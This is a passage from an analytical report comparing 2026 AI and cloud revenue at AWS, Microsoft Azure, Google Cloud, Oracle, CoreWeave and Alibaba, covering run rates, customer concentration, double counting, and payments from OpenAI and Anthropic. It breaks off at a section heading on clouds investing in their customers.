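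Alibaba has included T-Head, its chip-design subsidiary, in its cloud segment since the June quarter. The change makes AI's share of the segment harder to track, but it probably didn't alter the AI figure much, since Alibaba continued its count of consecutive quarters in which AI revenue at least doubled from a year earlier, which reached thirteen in the September quarter.

Multiplying one quarter's sales of computing equipment by four could overstate annual revenue, because a customer that buys equipment one quarter may not buy again the next. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that Alibaba's external cloud revenue grew by 64% in the September quarter, and by 67% without equipment sales. Equipment therefore slowed overall growth, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the AI figure comes from equipment.

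### How the three compare with AWS

The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four, except for Amazon, where it shows the published run rates. Amazon's latest AI figure is for the June quarter.

| Business | Run rate, quarter nearest January to March 2026 | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, AI | more than $15 billion | more than $25 billion (April to June) |
| Oracle, all cloud infrastructure | $19.6 billion (December to February) | $29.6 billion (June to August) |
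| Oracle, estimated AI part | about $9.5 billion | about $18 billion |
| CoreWeave, total revenue | $8.3 billion | $14.6 billion (July to September) |
| Alibaba, AI-related products | $5.2 billion | about $10.6 billion (July to September) |

Oracle, CoreWeave and Alibaba all had smaller AI businesses than AWS in early 2026, and CoreWeave and Alibaba then fell further behind. Between the March and June quarters, AWS's AI run rate grew by about two-thirds, while Alibaba's grew 38% in yuan and CoreWeave's grew 24%. The $10 billion that AWS added was more than CoreWeave's entire run rate in the March quarter. As a share of AWS's AI run rate, CoreWeave's fell from 55% to 41% and Alibaba's from 35% to 29%.

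Both companies grew faster in the September quarter, CoreWeave by 42% and Alibaba by 45%. Without an AI figure from Amazon for that quarter, it's unclear whether they regained any ground.

Oracle is the most likely of the three to come close to AWS. In September 2025, then chief executive Safra Catz forecast that cloud infrastructure revenue would rise from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $32 billion in fiscal 2027 and $144 billion in fiscal 2030, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years*. The run rate in the August 2026 quarter was close to the fiscal 2027 figure, with nine months of that year left. Oracle also delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers that quarter, almost three times the capacity it delivered the quarter before, and some of those chips would not yet have earned a full quarter's revenue.

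Alibaba's growth has less effect on AWS because its AI cloud business is centered on China. Its June results cite the research firm Omdia's estimate that Alibaba had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, the largest share. Its growth is still evidence that AI revenue can double in half a year even when no outside AI lab is a well-known major customer.

### Dependence on a few large buyers

Oracle's future growth depends on a handful of contracts. Its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, was $638 billion at the end of May 2026, up 363% from about $138 billion a year earlier. By Oracle's count, the backlog had already reached $455 billion by the end of August 2025, an increase of about $317 billion in three months. Oracle attributed that increase to four contracts with three customers, in a statement quoted in UBB Cluj's *Strong Cloud and Infrastructure growth, while RPO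 explodes over 350% for Oracle*.

Oracle's latest backlog is $664 billion, according to its September release. If the four contracts account for most of the $317 billion and remain largely unfulfilled, three customers make up nearly half of the backlog. OpenAI is very likely one of the three. Rallies' *Oracle Reports 84% AI Cloud Revenue Growth, Raises Fiscal-Year Outlook to $90B* names OpenAI and Meta among the customers behind Oracle's large AI data center contracts. The three-month increase in backlog is roughly the most OpenAI could have committed in that period.

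Catz said that Oracle had already booked most of the revenue in her five-year forecast. That makes the forecast firmer than an ordinary sales target, but it still depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. OpenAI would have to increase its revenue or raise more money to make the payments on a contract of that size, and Oracle has to build the data centers first.

CoreWeave's backlog was $99.4 billion at the end of March 2026 and about $132.5 billion by the end of September. Meta accounts for much of it. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Doubles Revenue to $2.1B as AI Cloud Backlog Nears $100B* reported that Meta signed a $21 billion commitment in March, which equals 21% of the March backlog. In 2025, Meta had also signed a six-year agreement worth up to $14.2 billion. Together, the two deals equal about 35% of the March backlog, or somewhat less if CoreWeave had already delivered part of the older one.

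OpenAI is another large buyer, and expanded its contract by $6.5 billion in 2025. According to a summary of CoreWeave's May 2026 earnings call, ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion, including Anthropic, a new customer. This backlog suggests that CoreWeave could survive the loss of any one customer more easily than a year earlier, but it is an imperfect guide to current dependence because a new contract may bring in little revenue until the data center opens.

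Alibaba appears to depend less on a few large customers. It said in August that more than 650 external customers in over 20 industries were using its Zhenwu AI chips through its cloud. That count doesn't show how much each customer spends, so a few carmakers or internet companies could still account for much of the spending.

### Revenue counted twice

The figures in this comparison can't be added to get the size of the AI cloud market, because these companies also sell to each other. CoreWeave's customers include hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Parameter's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Stock Drops as Third Quarter Beat Can't Offset Weak Outlook* described a sixth contract with one hyperscaler, which CoreWeave did not name.

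Suppose a business pays a large cloud $100 to run a model, and the cloud rents the chips from CoreWeave for $60. The large cloud reports $100 of AI revenue and CoreWeave reports $60, for a total of $160, although the business spent only $100. The same double counting happens if the large cloud uses the rented chips to run its own AI assistant.

Amazon's, Microsoft's and CoreWeave's AI run rates for the March quarter add up to about $60 billion. If CoreWeave had sold all its computing to the other two, $8.3 billion of that, or 14%, would be counted twice. The actual overlap must be smaller, because Meta and OpenAI buy from CoreWeave directly.

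AI revenue can be counted twice when a customer's payment to one cloud passes through an AI lab to another. For example, a customer might pay Amazon $100 to use an Anthropic model on Bedrock. If Amazon passes $70 to Anthropic, and Anthropic spends $40 of that on computing at CoreWeave, Amazon and CoreWeave could report $140 between them from a single $100 payment. Under net reporting, Amazon would record only the $30 it keeps, and the total would be $70. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue creates a similar overlap, because OpenAI may use the rest of the same customer's payment to rent computing from Oracle. Dividing work among several clouds doesn't by itself cause double counting. If OpenAI pays Oracle $50 and Microsoft $50 for computing, the two clouds correctly report $100 between them.

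Oracle also sells its database through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Revenue from these sales grew 531% in the February quarter. Depending on how the companies book the sales, two clouds could include the same payment in their total revenue. This would inflate the AI figures only if both counted the database as AI.

Double counting means that a cloud's AI revenue can exceed what its own data centers produce. A company that rents chips from CoreWeave and resells them at a small markup reports nearly the same revenue as one that built the data center itself. Each company's sales are still real, so double counting doesn't change how AWS ranks against any one of these rivals.

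## What filed cloud revenue shows

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report total cloud revenue every quarter, but none of them separates AI revenue from the rest. These totals are much harder to inflate than an AI run rate, because each is part of a company-wide figure. Microsoft's eight product lines for April to June 2026 add up exactly to its revenue of $90.007 billion, so it can report more revenue for Azure only by reporting less for another line. It can, however, count a product's revenue as AI without subtracting it from any other line.

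### What each total contains

AWS is one of Amazon's three business segments. Its revenue comes mostly from cloud services. It also sells some finished software, but no office suite on the scale of Microsoft's or Google's.

For years Microsoft gave only Azure's growth rate. On September 2 it published Azure's revenue for the previous eight quarters in a notice to the SEC (Microsoft, *Form 8-K*, 2026). The results of October 28 were the first to include a new quarter's revenue, though *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) described them as the first time the company had reported Azure's quarterly revenue. Microsoft "furnished" the September figures instead of filing them, which carries less legal liability, but it will use the same definitions in its filings from now on.

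Those definitions are narrower than before. Azure now covers cloud and AI services that customers pay for by use, plus virtual desktops. Microsoft moved GitHub's cloud services, other developer services and an AI security assistant into its Microsoft 365 line, and its healthcare cloud into a line for industry software. The new Azure is more like AWS and no longer includes the GitHub Copilot charges that had helped Azure's results in the June quarter. The change barely affected growth for the year to June, which eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) put at 40% under the new definition and 41% under the old one.

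Microsoft also reports a much larger total called Microsoft Cloud, which was $63.9 billion in the September quarter. That is 39% more than AWS's revenue, but it includes business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 and other software such as Dynamics 365, so Azure is the better match for AWS.

Google Cloud's total falls between Azure's and Microsoft Cloud's in scope. Most of it comes from Google Cloud Platform (GCP), which sells computing and AI services much as AWS does, but it also includes Workspace, Google's office software (ServerNews, 2026, *Microsoft изменила структуру отчётности и теперь будет сообщать данные об облаке Azure*). Alphabet doesn't publish Workspace's revenue, so outsiders can't subtract it. In October, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that GCP brought in the "vast majority" of the quarter's revenue (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent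 As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Including Workspace therefore makes Google Cloud look somewhat larger next to AWS, but it can't explain why the total doubled in a year.

### Revenue and profit in 2026

Growth rates in the table compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. Azure's figures all use the new definition.

| | January to March | April to June | July to September | Operating income, July to September |
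|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $37.6 billion, up 28% | $42.2 billion, up 37% | $46.0 billion, up 39% | $17.8 billion |
| Azure | $26.0 billion, up 40% | $29.4 billion, up 42% | $33.2 billion, up 48% | not published |
| Google Cloud | $20.0 billion, up 63% | $24.8 billion, up 82% | $30.7 billion, up 103% | $11.1 billion |

Growth sped up at all three clouds in both of the later quarters. Most of AWS's acceleration came by June, when growth reached 37% (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), while Google Cloud kept accelerating. Google Cloud grew 82% in the June quarter (Moyo, 2026, *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*), already about twice Azure's rate.

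Operating income is a business's revenue minus its running costs, before interest and tax. AWS's operating income rose 55% over the year, from $11.43 billion to $17.77 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Google Cloud's roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

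AWS's operating margin was 38.6% in the latest quarter and Google Cloud's was 36.2%, compared with about 35% and 24% a year earlier. Google Cloud made most of its gain before the latest quarter. Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026), a blog post that works from Alphabet's filing, puts Google Cloud's margin for April to June at 35.6%. At both companies, operating income rose by nearly 50 cents for each additional dollar of revenue over the year. Google Cloud's revenue grew faster than AWS's, and its reported margin rose as well.

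But reported margins can make a cloud business look more profitable than it is when it is building quickly. Companies spread the cost of chips and data centers over several years of use, so operating income in any period reflects only part of that period's spending. AWS's high profit in the September quarter is therefore consistent with Amazon's negative free cash flow over the twelve months to September.

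Microsoft does not report a profit figure for Azure. Its Agents and Infra segment had an operating margin of 49% in the June quarter, but that segment includes Microsoft 365 and software licenses. Until this year Microsoft also reported an Intelligent Cloud segment, which got about three-quarters of its revenue from Azure and had a margin of 41% in the same quarter. When Microsoft replaced that segment, it began reporting Azure's revenue but removed the closest available guide to Azure's profit.

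### Dollars added over a year

In the September quarter, Google Cloud grew fastest, followed by Azure and then AWS. Google Cloud also added the most revenue over the year, but AWS added more than Azure.

| Revenue added over a year | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $7.7 billion | $11.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| AWS | $8.3 billion | $11.3 billion | $13.0 billion |
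| Azure | $7.5 billion | $8.7 billion | $10.8 billion |

The rankings differ because growth rates depend on starting revenue, which varied widely among the three clouds. In the September quarter of 2025, AWS had $33.0 billion of revenue, Azure $22.4 billion and Google Cloud $15.2 billion. AWS would have needed to grow 47% to add as many dollars as Google Cloud did, and it would have needed to add $34 billion to match Google Cloud's growth rate.

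Revenue growth in dollars is the better measure of which cloud is winning the most new business, while percentage growth is the better measure of whether the leader's relative advantage is shrinking. The two can favor different companies, as they do for AWS and Azure. Over the year, AWS's quarterly revenue lead over Azure grew from $10.6 billion to $12.8 billion, but AWS went from 1.47 times Azure's size to 1.39 times.

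Google Cloud gained on AWS by both measures, but only recently in dollars. AWS added slightly more revenue than Google Cloud in the first quarter, and the two added almost the same amount in the second. Google Cloud's lead in added revenue therefore comes from a single quarter, which included an unusual kind of sale.

### Sales of TPU systems

Google used to offer its TPU chips only inside its own cloud, but it now also sells complete TPU systems to customers for their own data centers. Kurian described a system as hardware assembled with software, compilers and optical networking. Haranas reports that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth.

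A company normally books revenue from equipment it sells when the customer receives it, and revenue from equipment it rents out as the customer uses it. Suppose a customer needs $4 billion of AI computing over four years. If it buys TPU systems, Google might book most of the $4 billion in one quarter. If it rents the same computing from AWS at a steady rate, Amazon books $250 million a quarter for sixteen quarters. The two deals would be the same size, but Google Cloud's growth would look far higher at first and might drop once it had delivered the systems. Google could book part of its revenue over a longer period, for the software and services that come with the systems.

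Google did not publish the value of its TPU system sales. They would need to be fairly large to change the ranking by added revenue. If Google Cloud had no such sales a year earlier, $2.6 billion of them in the September quarter, or 8% of its revenue, would account for its lead over AWS, and $4.7 billion would account for its lead over Azure. Kurian told analysts that cloud growth without TPU systems was "very, very strong". Even without $4.7 billion of system sales, Google Cloud would have grown by 71%, so it was almost certainly the fastest-growing of the three. It is uncertain whether it also added more cloud business than AWS.

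Revenue from TPU systems can also be counted twice. Google has partnered with Oracle and Crux AI to offer the systems through them. If a provider buys a system and rents it out, Google books the sale and the provider books the rent.

### How much of AWS's growth AI can explain

AWS's revenue rose from about $29.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $37.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of $8.3 billion. The AI run rate of $15 billion implies AI revenue of $3.75 billion for the same quarter. If AWS had earned nothing from AI a year earlier, AI would account for about 45% of the increase. AWS had some AI revenue in early 2025, so the actual share was lower.

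Amazon did not say in April how fast its AI revenue was growing. The table tries several starting points.

| AI revenue in early 2025 | AI's share of AWS's growth | Growth in the rest of AWS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| $0.75 billion (AI grew fivefold) | 36% | 19% |
| $1.25 billion (AI tripled) | 30% | 21% |
| $1.875 billion (AI doubled) | 23% | 23% |

AWS's AI revenue probably grew by about 100% or more, since Amazon reported triple-digit AI growth for the following quarter. AI as Amazon defines it therefore most likely supplied 25% to 45% of AWS's growth, while the rest of the business grew by 16% to 23%.

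The 45% ceiling depends on AWS's growth rate and its AI run rate, and neither figure is exact. Rounding in the 28% growth rate moves the ceiling by no more than about a percentage point. If Amazon calculated the run rate from March alone and AI revenue was growing by 6% a month, AI revenue for the quarter was nearer $3.5 billion and the ceiling drops to 43%. Amazon put the run rate at "over $15 billion", and a true figure of $17 billion would raise the ceiling to 51%. AI could explain all of AWS's growth only if the run rate had been $33 billion, more than twice what Amazon announced, so a large part of the growth came from products that Amazon does not call AI.

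Microsoft's AI run rate rose from about $16.6 billion to $37 billion over the year to the same quarter, which is $5.1 billion more revenue a quarter. That equals 68% of the $7.5 billion increase in Azure's quarterly revenue. Some of the AI revenue came from Copilot subscriptions, which are outside Azure, so AI's share of Azure's growth was smaller. Cloud services made up an estimated 85% of Microsoft's AI revenue in late 2024. If they made up the same proportion of the increase, AI accounted for about 58% of Azure's growth. Either Azure depends more on AI for its growth than AWS does, or Microsoft counts more of its cloud revenue as AI.

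### What drove the rest of AWS's growth

Ordinary cloud demand is the simplest explanation. Companies are still moving websites, databases and internal systems out of their own data centers, and they would do some of this without AI. Such demand was apparently strong at Google too, since Kurian credited its growth in the September quarter to both AI and "core GCP".

However, Jassy has argued that some customers buy ordinary cloud services because of AI. Kurian made the same point about Google's customers, and Microsoft told analysts in July that CPUs matter as much as AI chips for running agents. These claims come from the sellers, who benefit if investors believe that AI increases sales of their other services.

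An order from Meta is more concrete. Amazon (2026) announced in its first-quarter results that Meta would use tens of millions of Graviton CPU cores for work behind its AI agents. That work doesn't run on AI chips, so Amazon would apparently count it as core. Because the order was announced with the first-quarter results, Meta had probably used little of the capacity by the end of March, and the order can't explain much of that quarter's growth. It is better evidence of where later core growth comes from.

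Amazon's definition of AI might also exclude other revenue, such as some server rentals or some of the computing that AI labs buy. Any such revenue would show up as growth in core. Net reporting of Bedrock sales would also make the AI figure smaller, but it wouldn't add to growth in core. If Amazon books only its own cut of a customer's payment, the developer's share is missing from AWS's total as well as from AI revenue.

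The last two explanations partly overlap. Meta's Graviton order is an AI customer buying an ordinary service, but a broader definition of AI revenue would also include it. The filed totals don't separate such revenue from ordinary demand, but they suggest that ordinary demand was substantial. Core's quarterly revenue rose by at least $4.5 billion over the year. To account for all of that growth, AI customers would have had to increase their spending on other services by about $1.20 for every dollar AWS earned from AI, which is a lot given that AI chips are usually the most expensive part of the work. Unless Amazon's definition leaves out a large amount of AI computing, ordinary demand probably explains a good part of AWS's first-quarter growth.

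### How far the April figure has aged

Jassy's April letter gave AWS's AI run rate for the first quarter. By the third quarter, AWS's total quarterly revenue had risen by $8.4 billion, or 22%, while Azure's had risen 28% and Google Cloud's 54%. AWS's revenue was almost 1.9 times Google Cloud's in the first quarter and 1.5 times in the third, so the April figure dates from a time when AWS had a noticeably larger lead.

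AI's possible share of AWS's growth has also changed. In the June quarter, AWS's revenue rose $11.3 billion from a year earlier, and AI accounted for between $3.1 billion and $6.25 billion of that increase, or 28% to 55%.

AWS's revenue from everything other than AI also grew. If the two published AI run rates were exact, it rose from $33.85 billion in the first quarter to $35.95 billion in the second, an increase of 6% in three months, or about 27% a year at that pace.

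The missing AI figure for the September quarter can't be calculated from AWS's total revenue, which rose $3.8 billion from the June quarter. If core revenue didn't grow at all, quarterly AI revenue would have reached about $10 billion, a run rate of $40 billion. If core grew by another 6%, the AI run rate would be about $31 billion. If core grew by nearly 11%, AI revenue would not have changed from the June quarter. The middle case is the most natural guess, but the filed revenue is consistent with all three.

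Jassy's forecast also covers AWS as a whole, not AI alone. In October he projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If AWS also grows by 40% in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue for the year will be about $175 billion. The forecast then implies at least $246 billion in 2027 and $344 billion in 2028. AWS would have to add about $70 billion in 2027, compared with about $47 billion in 2026.

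Growth of 40% would be only slightly above the latest quarter's 39.3%, and growth has been rising. D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy told analysts customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly Amazon can build. Jassy expects AWS to become a business of more than $1 trillion within five to ten years. From $175 billion, that would take yearly growth of about 42% over five years or 19% over ten.

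AWS could meet the forecast without AI supplying most of the growth. AI made up about 15% of AWS's revenue in the June quarter. From that base, AWS could grow 40% in a year if core revenue grew 30% and AI revenue roughly doubled. If core revenue grew only 20%, AI revenue would have to rise about 155%.

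## How much of the revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Subtracting that from its $37 billion AI run rate leaves about $13 billion, less than the $15 billion Amazon reported for AWS. By this calculation, AWS had the larger AI business among customers other than the big labs, though Microsoft's total was about 2.5 times as large.

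But that calculation subtracts a full year's revenue from a run rate for the March quarter. It also removes an AI lab's revenue from Microsoft's figure but not from Amazon's, although Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a large AWS customer. Excluding Anthropic's revenue from Amazon's figure would probably eliminate most or all of AWS's apparent lead.

### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft

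The $24.1 billion figure comes from Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC. Microsoft disclosed the amount because it owns about 25% of OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a related party under accounting rules. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports from the quarterly filing that Microsoft recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI for July to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising in the quarter.

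Microsoft's annual figure of $24.1 billion covers all "commercial arrangements with OpenAI, inclusive of revenue-sharing payments". That includes both OpenAI's rent for Azure's data centers and the share of its own sales that it pays Microsoft, and Microsoft doesn't disclose the split. If a fifth was revenue share, $4.8 billion wasn't payment for computing.

Microsoft had also not collected all of this money. OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion on June 30, 2026, equal to three months of revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate. If OpenAI's spending rose during the year, the debt covers less than three months of billing. It may only reflect ordinary payment terms.

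OpenAI's own accounts suggest payments of a similar size. Close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, or a little under $17 billion, went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If the accounts cover calendar 2025, which ended six months before Microsoft's fiscal year did, rising spending could explain why the amount is lower.

### Testing the 70% estimate

Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplies around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The Next Web reports that Bloomberg assumed Microsoft's AI business kept growing at 123% a year, which gave AI revenue of about $34 billion for the year to June. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI is about 71% of that.

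The estimate therefore compares revenue with another figure for the same year. Dividing by the $37 billion run rate would have mixed annual and annualized figures and given 65%.

The $34 billion can be reproduced from the March quarter's $9.25 billion. At 22% growth a quarter, the four quarters come to $6.2 billion, $7.6 billion, $9.25 billion and $11.3 billion, or $34.3 billion in total.

The June quarter is the least certain part of this total because Microsoft published no AI revenue figure for it. If AI revenue had stayed at $9.25 billion that quarter, the year's total would have been $32.3 billion and OpenAI's share 75%. If it had risen to $14 billion, OpenAI's share would have been 65%.

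A larger error could come from assuming that Microsoft's AI total includes every dollar from OpenAI. If Microsoft left out the revenue share, and that was a fifth of the payments, OpenAI's part would fall to $19.3 billion, or 57%. Around 70% is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence for "more than half" is much stronger.

### Microsoft without OpenAI

Microsoft hasn't published OpenAI's spending for the March quarter, so an exact subtraction isn't possible. The annual total averages $6.0 billion a quarter. The table shows what remains if OpenAI spent more or less than that in the March quarter.

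| OpenAI's payments, January to March 2026 | Annualized | Microsoft's remaining AI run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5.0 billion | $20 billion | $17 billion |
| $5.5 billion | $22 billion | $15 billion |
| $6.0 billion (the year's average) | $24 billion | $13 billion |
| $6.5 billion | $26 billion | $11 billion |
| $7.5 billion | $30 billion | $7 billion |
| $8.3 billion | $33 billion | $4 billion |

The figure in the last row is close to an upper limit. In its filing for the March quarter, Microsoft (2026) said that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its $82.9 billion in revenue. OpenAI therefore can't have paid more than $8.3 billion that quarter, if Microsoft counted the revenue share as revenue from a customer when it applied that test.

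The $10 billion for July to September helps narrow the range. Suppose OpenAI's payments grew at a constant rate, totaled $24.1 billion over four quarters and reached $10 billion in the fifth. They would have grown by about 24% a quarter and been $6.5 billion in the March quarter. Microsoft's AI run rate without OpenAI would then be about $11 billion.

The remainder would match AWS's $15 billion only if OpenAI had paid $5.5 billion in the third quarter, 9% below its average, even though its spending was almost certainly rising that year. This is possible, because a lab's computing bill can fall when it finishes training a model, but it isn't the most likely case.

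The $11 billion still includes an estimated $4.8 billion from seats for Microsoft's Copilot software. Subtracting that leaves about $6 billion for AI services that Azure sold to customers other than OpenAI. Sales of OpenAI's models through Azure are part of that $6 billion, because the businesses that use them pay Microsoft directly.

The same calculation can't be done for the September quarter. OpenAI's $10 billion that quarter annualizes to $40 billion, more than Microsoft's entire AI run rate in March, so the total must have grown a great deal since then. If OpenAI still supplied 70% of it, the total would be about $57 billion.

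If Microsoft booked all of OpenAI's payments under Azure, they would equal 30% of Azure's $33.2 billion of revenue in that quarter. Assuming constant growth, the payments would have risen by about $5.7 billion over the year, a little more than half of the $10.8 billion that Azure added. Some of the revenue share may belong to another product line, in which case OpenAI would account for less of Azure's revenue.

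### What Anthropic pays the clouds

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026. Its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft each require it to pay a minimum amount, regardless of how much computing it uses. An amended filing on November 2 raised the minimum owed to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The table uses the amended figures and the yearly averages calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

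| Cloud | Minimum | Period begins | Period ends | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 | July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 | April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 | mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |

All three periods began after the March quarter, so the minimums don't show what Anthropic was paying when Amazon announced its $15 billion AI run rate. The averages also don't show what Anthropic pays now, because payments probably start low and rise as the clouds open new data centers.

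Older estimates are out of date. In February, The Information used Anthropic's forecasts to estimate that Anthropic would pay the three clouds at least $80 billion through 2029 to run Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026). If spread evenly over the contract terms, the minimums come to more than $120 billion by the end of 2029, though they may also cover training.

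Anthropic's costs allow a better estimate for the March quarter. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reported from the prospectus that compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026 were 55% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9.0 billion. Sean gives the third-quarter cost as $9.86 billion, up about 77% from the second, which puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion and leaves $3.4 billion for January to March.

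The $3.4 billion covers every supplier, so it is the most any one cloud could have earned from selling computing to Anthropic that quarter. It is an accounting cost, though, which can differ somewhat from what the suppliers billed.

### AWS without Anthropic

AWS's AI revenue in the March quarter was about $3.75 billion, only slightly more than Anthropic's whole computing bill. The share of AWS's figure that came from Anthropic therefore depends mainly on how Anthropic divided its spending among cloud providers.

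| Amazon's share of Anthropic's computing costs | Annualized payments to Amazon | AWS's remaining AI run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 40% | $5.4 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 60% | $8.2 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 80% | $10.9 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 100% | $13.6 billion | $1.4 billion |

The later contracts suggest that roughly 40% of Anthropic's cloud spending went to AWS, since Amazon's yearly minimum is 40% of the combined minimum for Amazon and Google, though this is a rough guide to spending before the contracts began. At that share, Anthropic would account for a little over a third of AWS's AI revenue, which is large but well below OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue.

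If Amazon received 40% of Anthropic's spending, AWS's remaining run rate is $9.6 billion, compared with about $11 billion at Microsoft. The estimates are too uncertain to rank companies that close together. AWS stays ahead of Microsoft only if Amazon's share was less than about 30%. Leaving out Copilot seats as well lowers Microsoft's remainder to about $6 billion, and AWS then stays ahead unless Amazon's share was more than about two-thirds.

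OpenAI also had a contract with AWS, and subtracting what it paid in the quarter would lower AWS's remainder by an unknown amount. Some of what Anthropic buys from AWS, such as storage and ordinary CPU servers, may already be outside Amazon's AI total, in which case subtracting Anthropic's whole bill would remove too much.

AWS's dependence on Anthropic doesn't seem to have changed much by the June quarter. Anthropic's computing costs rose about 64% between the two quarters, and AWS's AI revenue rose by about two-thirds. Anthropic can't have been the only source of that growth, because its computing costs rose by $2.2 billion across all suppliers, while AWS's AI revenue rose by about $2.5 billion.

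### Google and other suppliers

Google's growth of nearly 800% needs no such correction because it already excludes computing sold to Anthropic. Anthropic's spending is better compared with Google Cloud's total revenue. Its bill of $3.4 billion in the March quarter equals 17% of that revenue, and its $5.6 billion in the June quarter equals 22%. These percentages are upper limits because they assume Google received all of the spending. If Google received 60%, Anthropic supplied about 10% of Google Cloud's revenue in the March quarter and 13% in the June quarter.

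Anthropic may have contributed more to Google Cloud's growth in the September quarter. Anthropic's computing costs rose by $4.3 billion from the quarter before, while Google Cloud's revenue rose by $5.9 billion. But by then Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX. Zinner reports that the rental will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the average minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined.

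Even Anthropic's spending on TPUs won't all go to Google. Anthropic plans to buy additional TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, and Google is only one of the providers.

Anthropic will matter more to Microsoft's AI revenue from now on. Its minimum spending commitment to Microsoft began only in November 2026, so it probably contributed little to Microsoft's $37 billion run rate. At $6.7 billion a year, the commitment would equal 18% of that run rate. A future version of this comparison would need to subtract revenue from both OpenAI and Anthropic from Microsoft's total.

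### A $100 sale under gross and net reporting

Anthropic is a supplier to the clouds as well as a customer, because the clouds sell access to Claude alongside other models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a business pays $100 to use Claude through AWS. Amazon charges a $20 fee for the sale, and Anthropic pays AWS $40 for the computing that runs the model.

| | Amazon reports the sale net | Amazon reports the sale gross |
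|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the sale | $20 | $100 |
| Revenue from Anthropic's computing | $40 | $40 |
| Total AI revenue | $60 | $140 |
| Passed on to Anthropic | nothing booked as a cost | $80 |
| Left for Amazon | $60 | $60 |

Amazon is equally well off in both columns, but its AI revenue is more than twice as high under gross reporting. In practice, accountants might require Amazon to subtract some of its payments to Anthropic from what Anthropic pays it, which would reduce the $140.

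A seller that controls the service before the customer receives it must book the full price as revenue, while a company that only arranges the sale must book just its fee.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the clouds only arrange the sale. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full amount and records the clouds' share as a sales and marketing cost. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic says it will form "direct contractual relationships with our customers while paying a fee" to each cloud. If Anthropic is the seller, Amazon, Google and Microsoft should normally report only the fee as revenue.

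That conclusion may not apply to every sale. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock and through a separate service that gives AWS customers access to Anthropic's own platform. A direct contract with Anthropic fits the separate service more obviously than it fits Bedrock. On Bedrock, Amazon might control the product enough to count as the seller, at least under earlier contracts.

The effect on Amazon's $15 billion could be large. Sales through the clouds' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic's total revenue in the March quarter was about $4.8 billion, calculated by the same method as its computing costs. If that share held for the quarter, about $2.3 billion came through the three clouds.

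If AWS had handled all of those sales, gross reporting would have added as much as $9 billion to its run rate, while net reporting would have added only the fees, which were probably small by comparison. The Information estimated in February that the three clouds' combined cut would be $1.9 billion in 2026, but Anthropic's sales have since grown so fast that the real amount may be higher.

Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models probably work differently. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* describes OpenAI as reporting these sales net, which would make Microsoft the seller, but the note is weak evidence. In any case, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of these sales, so it keeps the full $100 and can report it under either method.

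The same customer spending can therefore add different amounts to Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue. A $100 purchase of an OpenAI model on Azure adds $100 to Microsoft's figure. If Amazon reports net, a $100 purchase of Claude on AWS adds $60 in the example, or only the $20 fee once Anthropic's own payments are excluded. Comparing the clouds without the labs' payments is somewhat unfair to AWS because its remaining AI revenue may include only the fees on its Claude sales.

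### Clouds that invest in their customers

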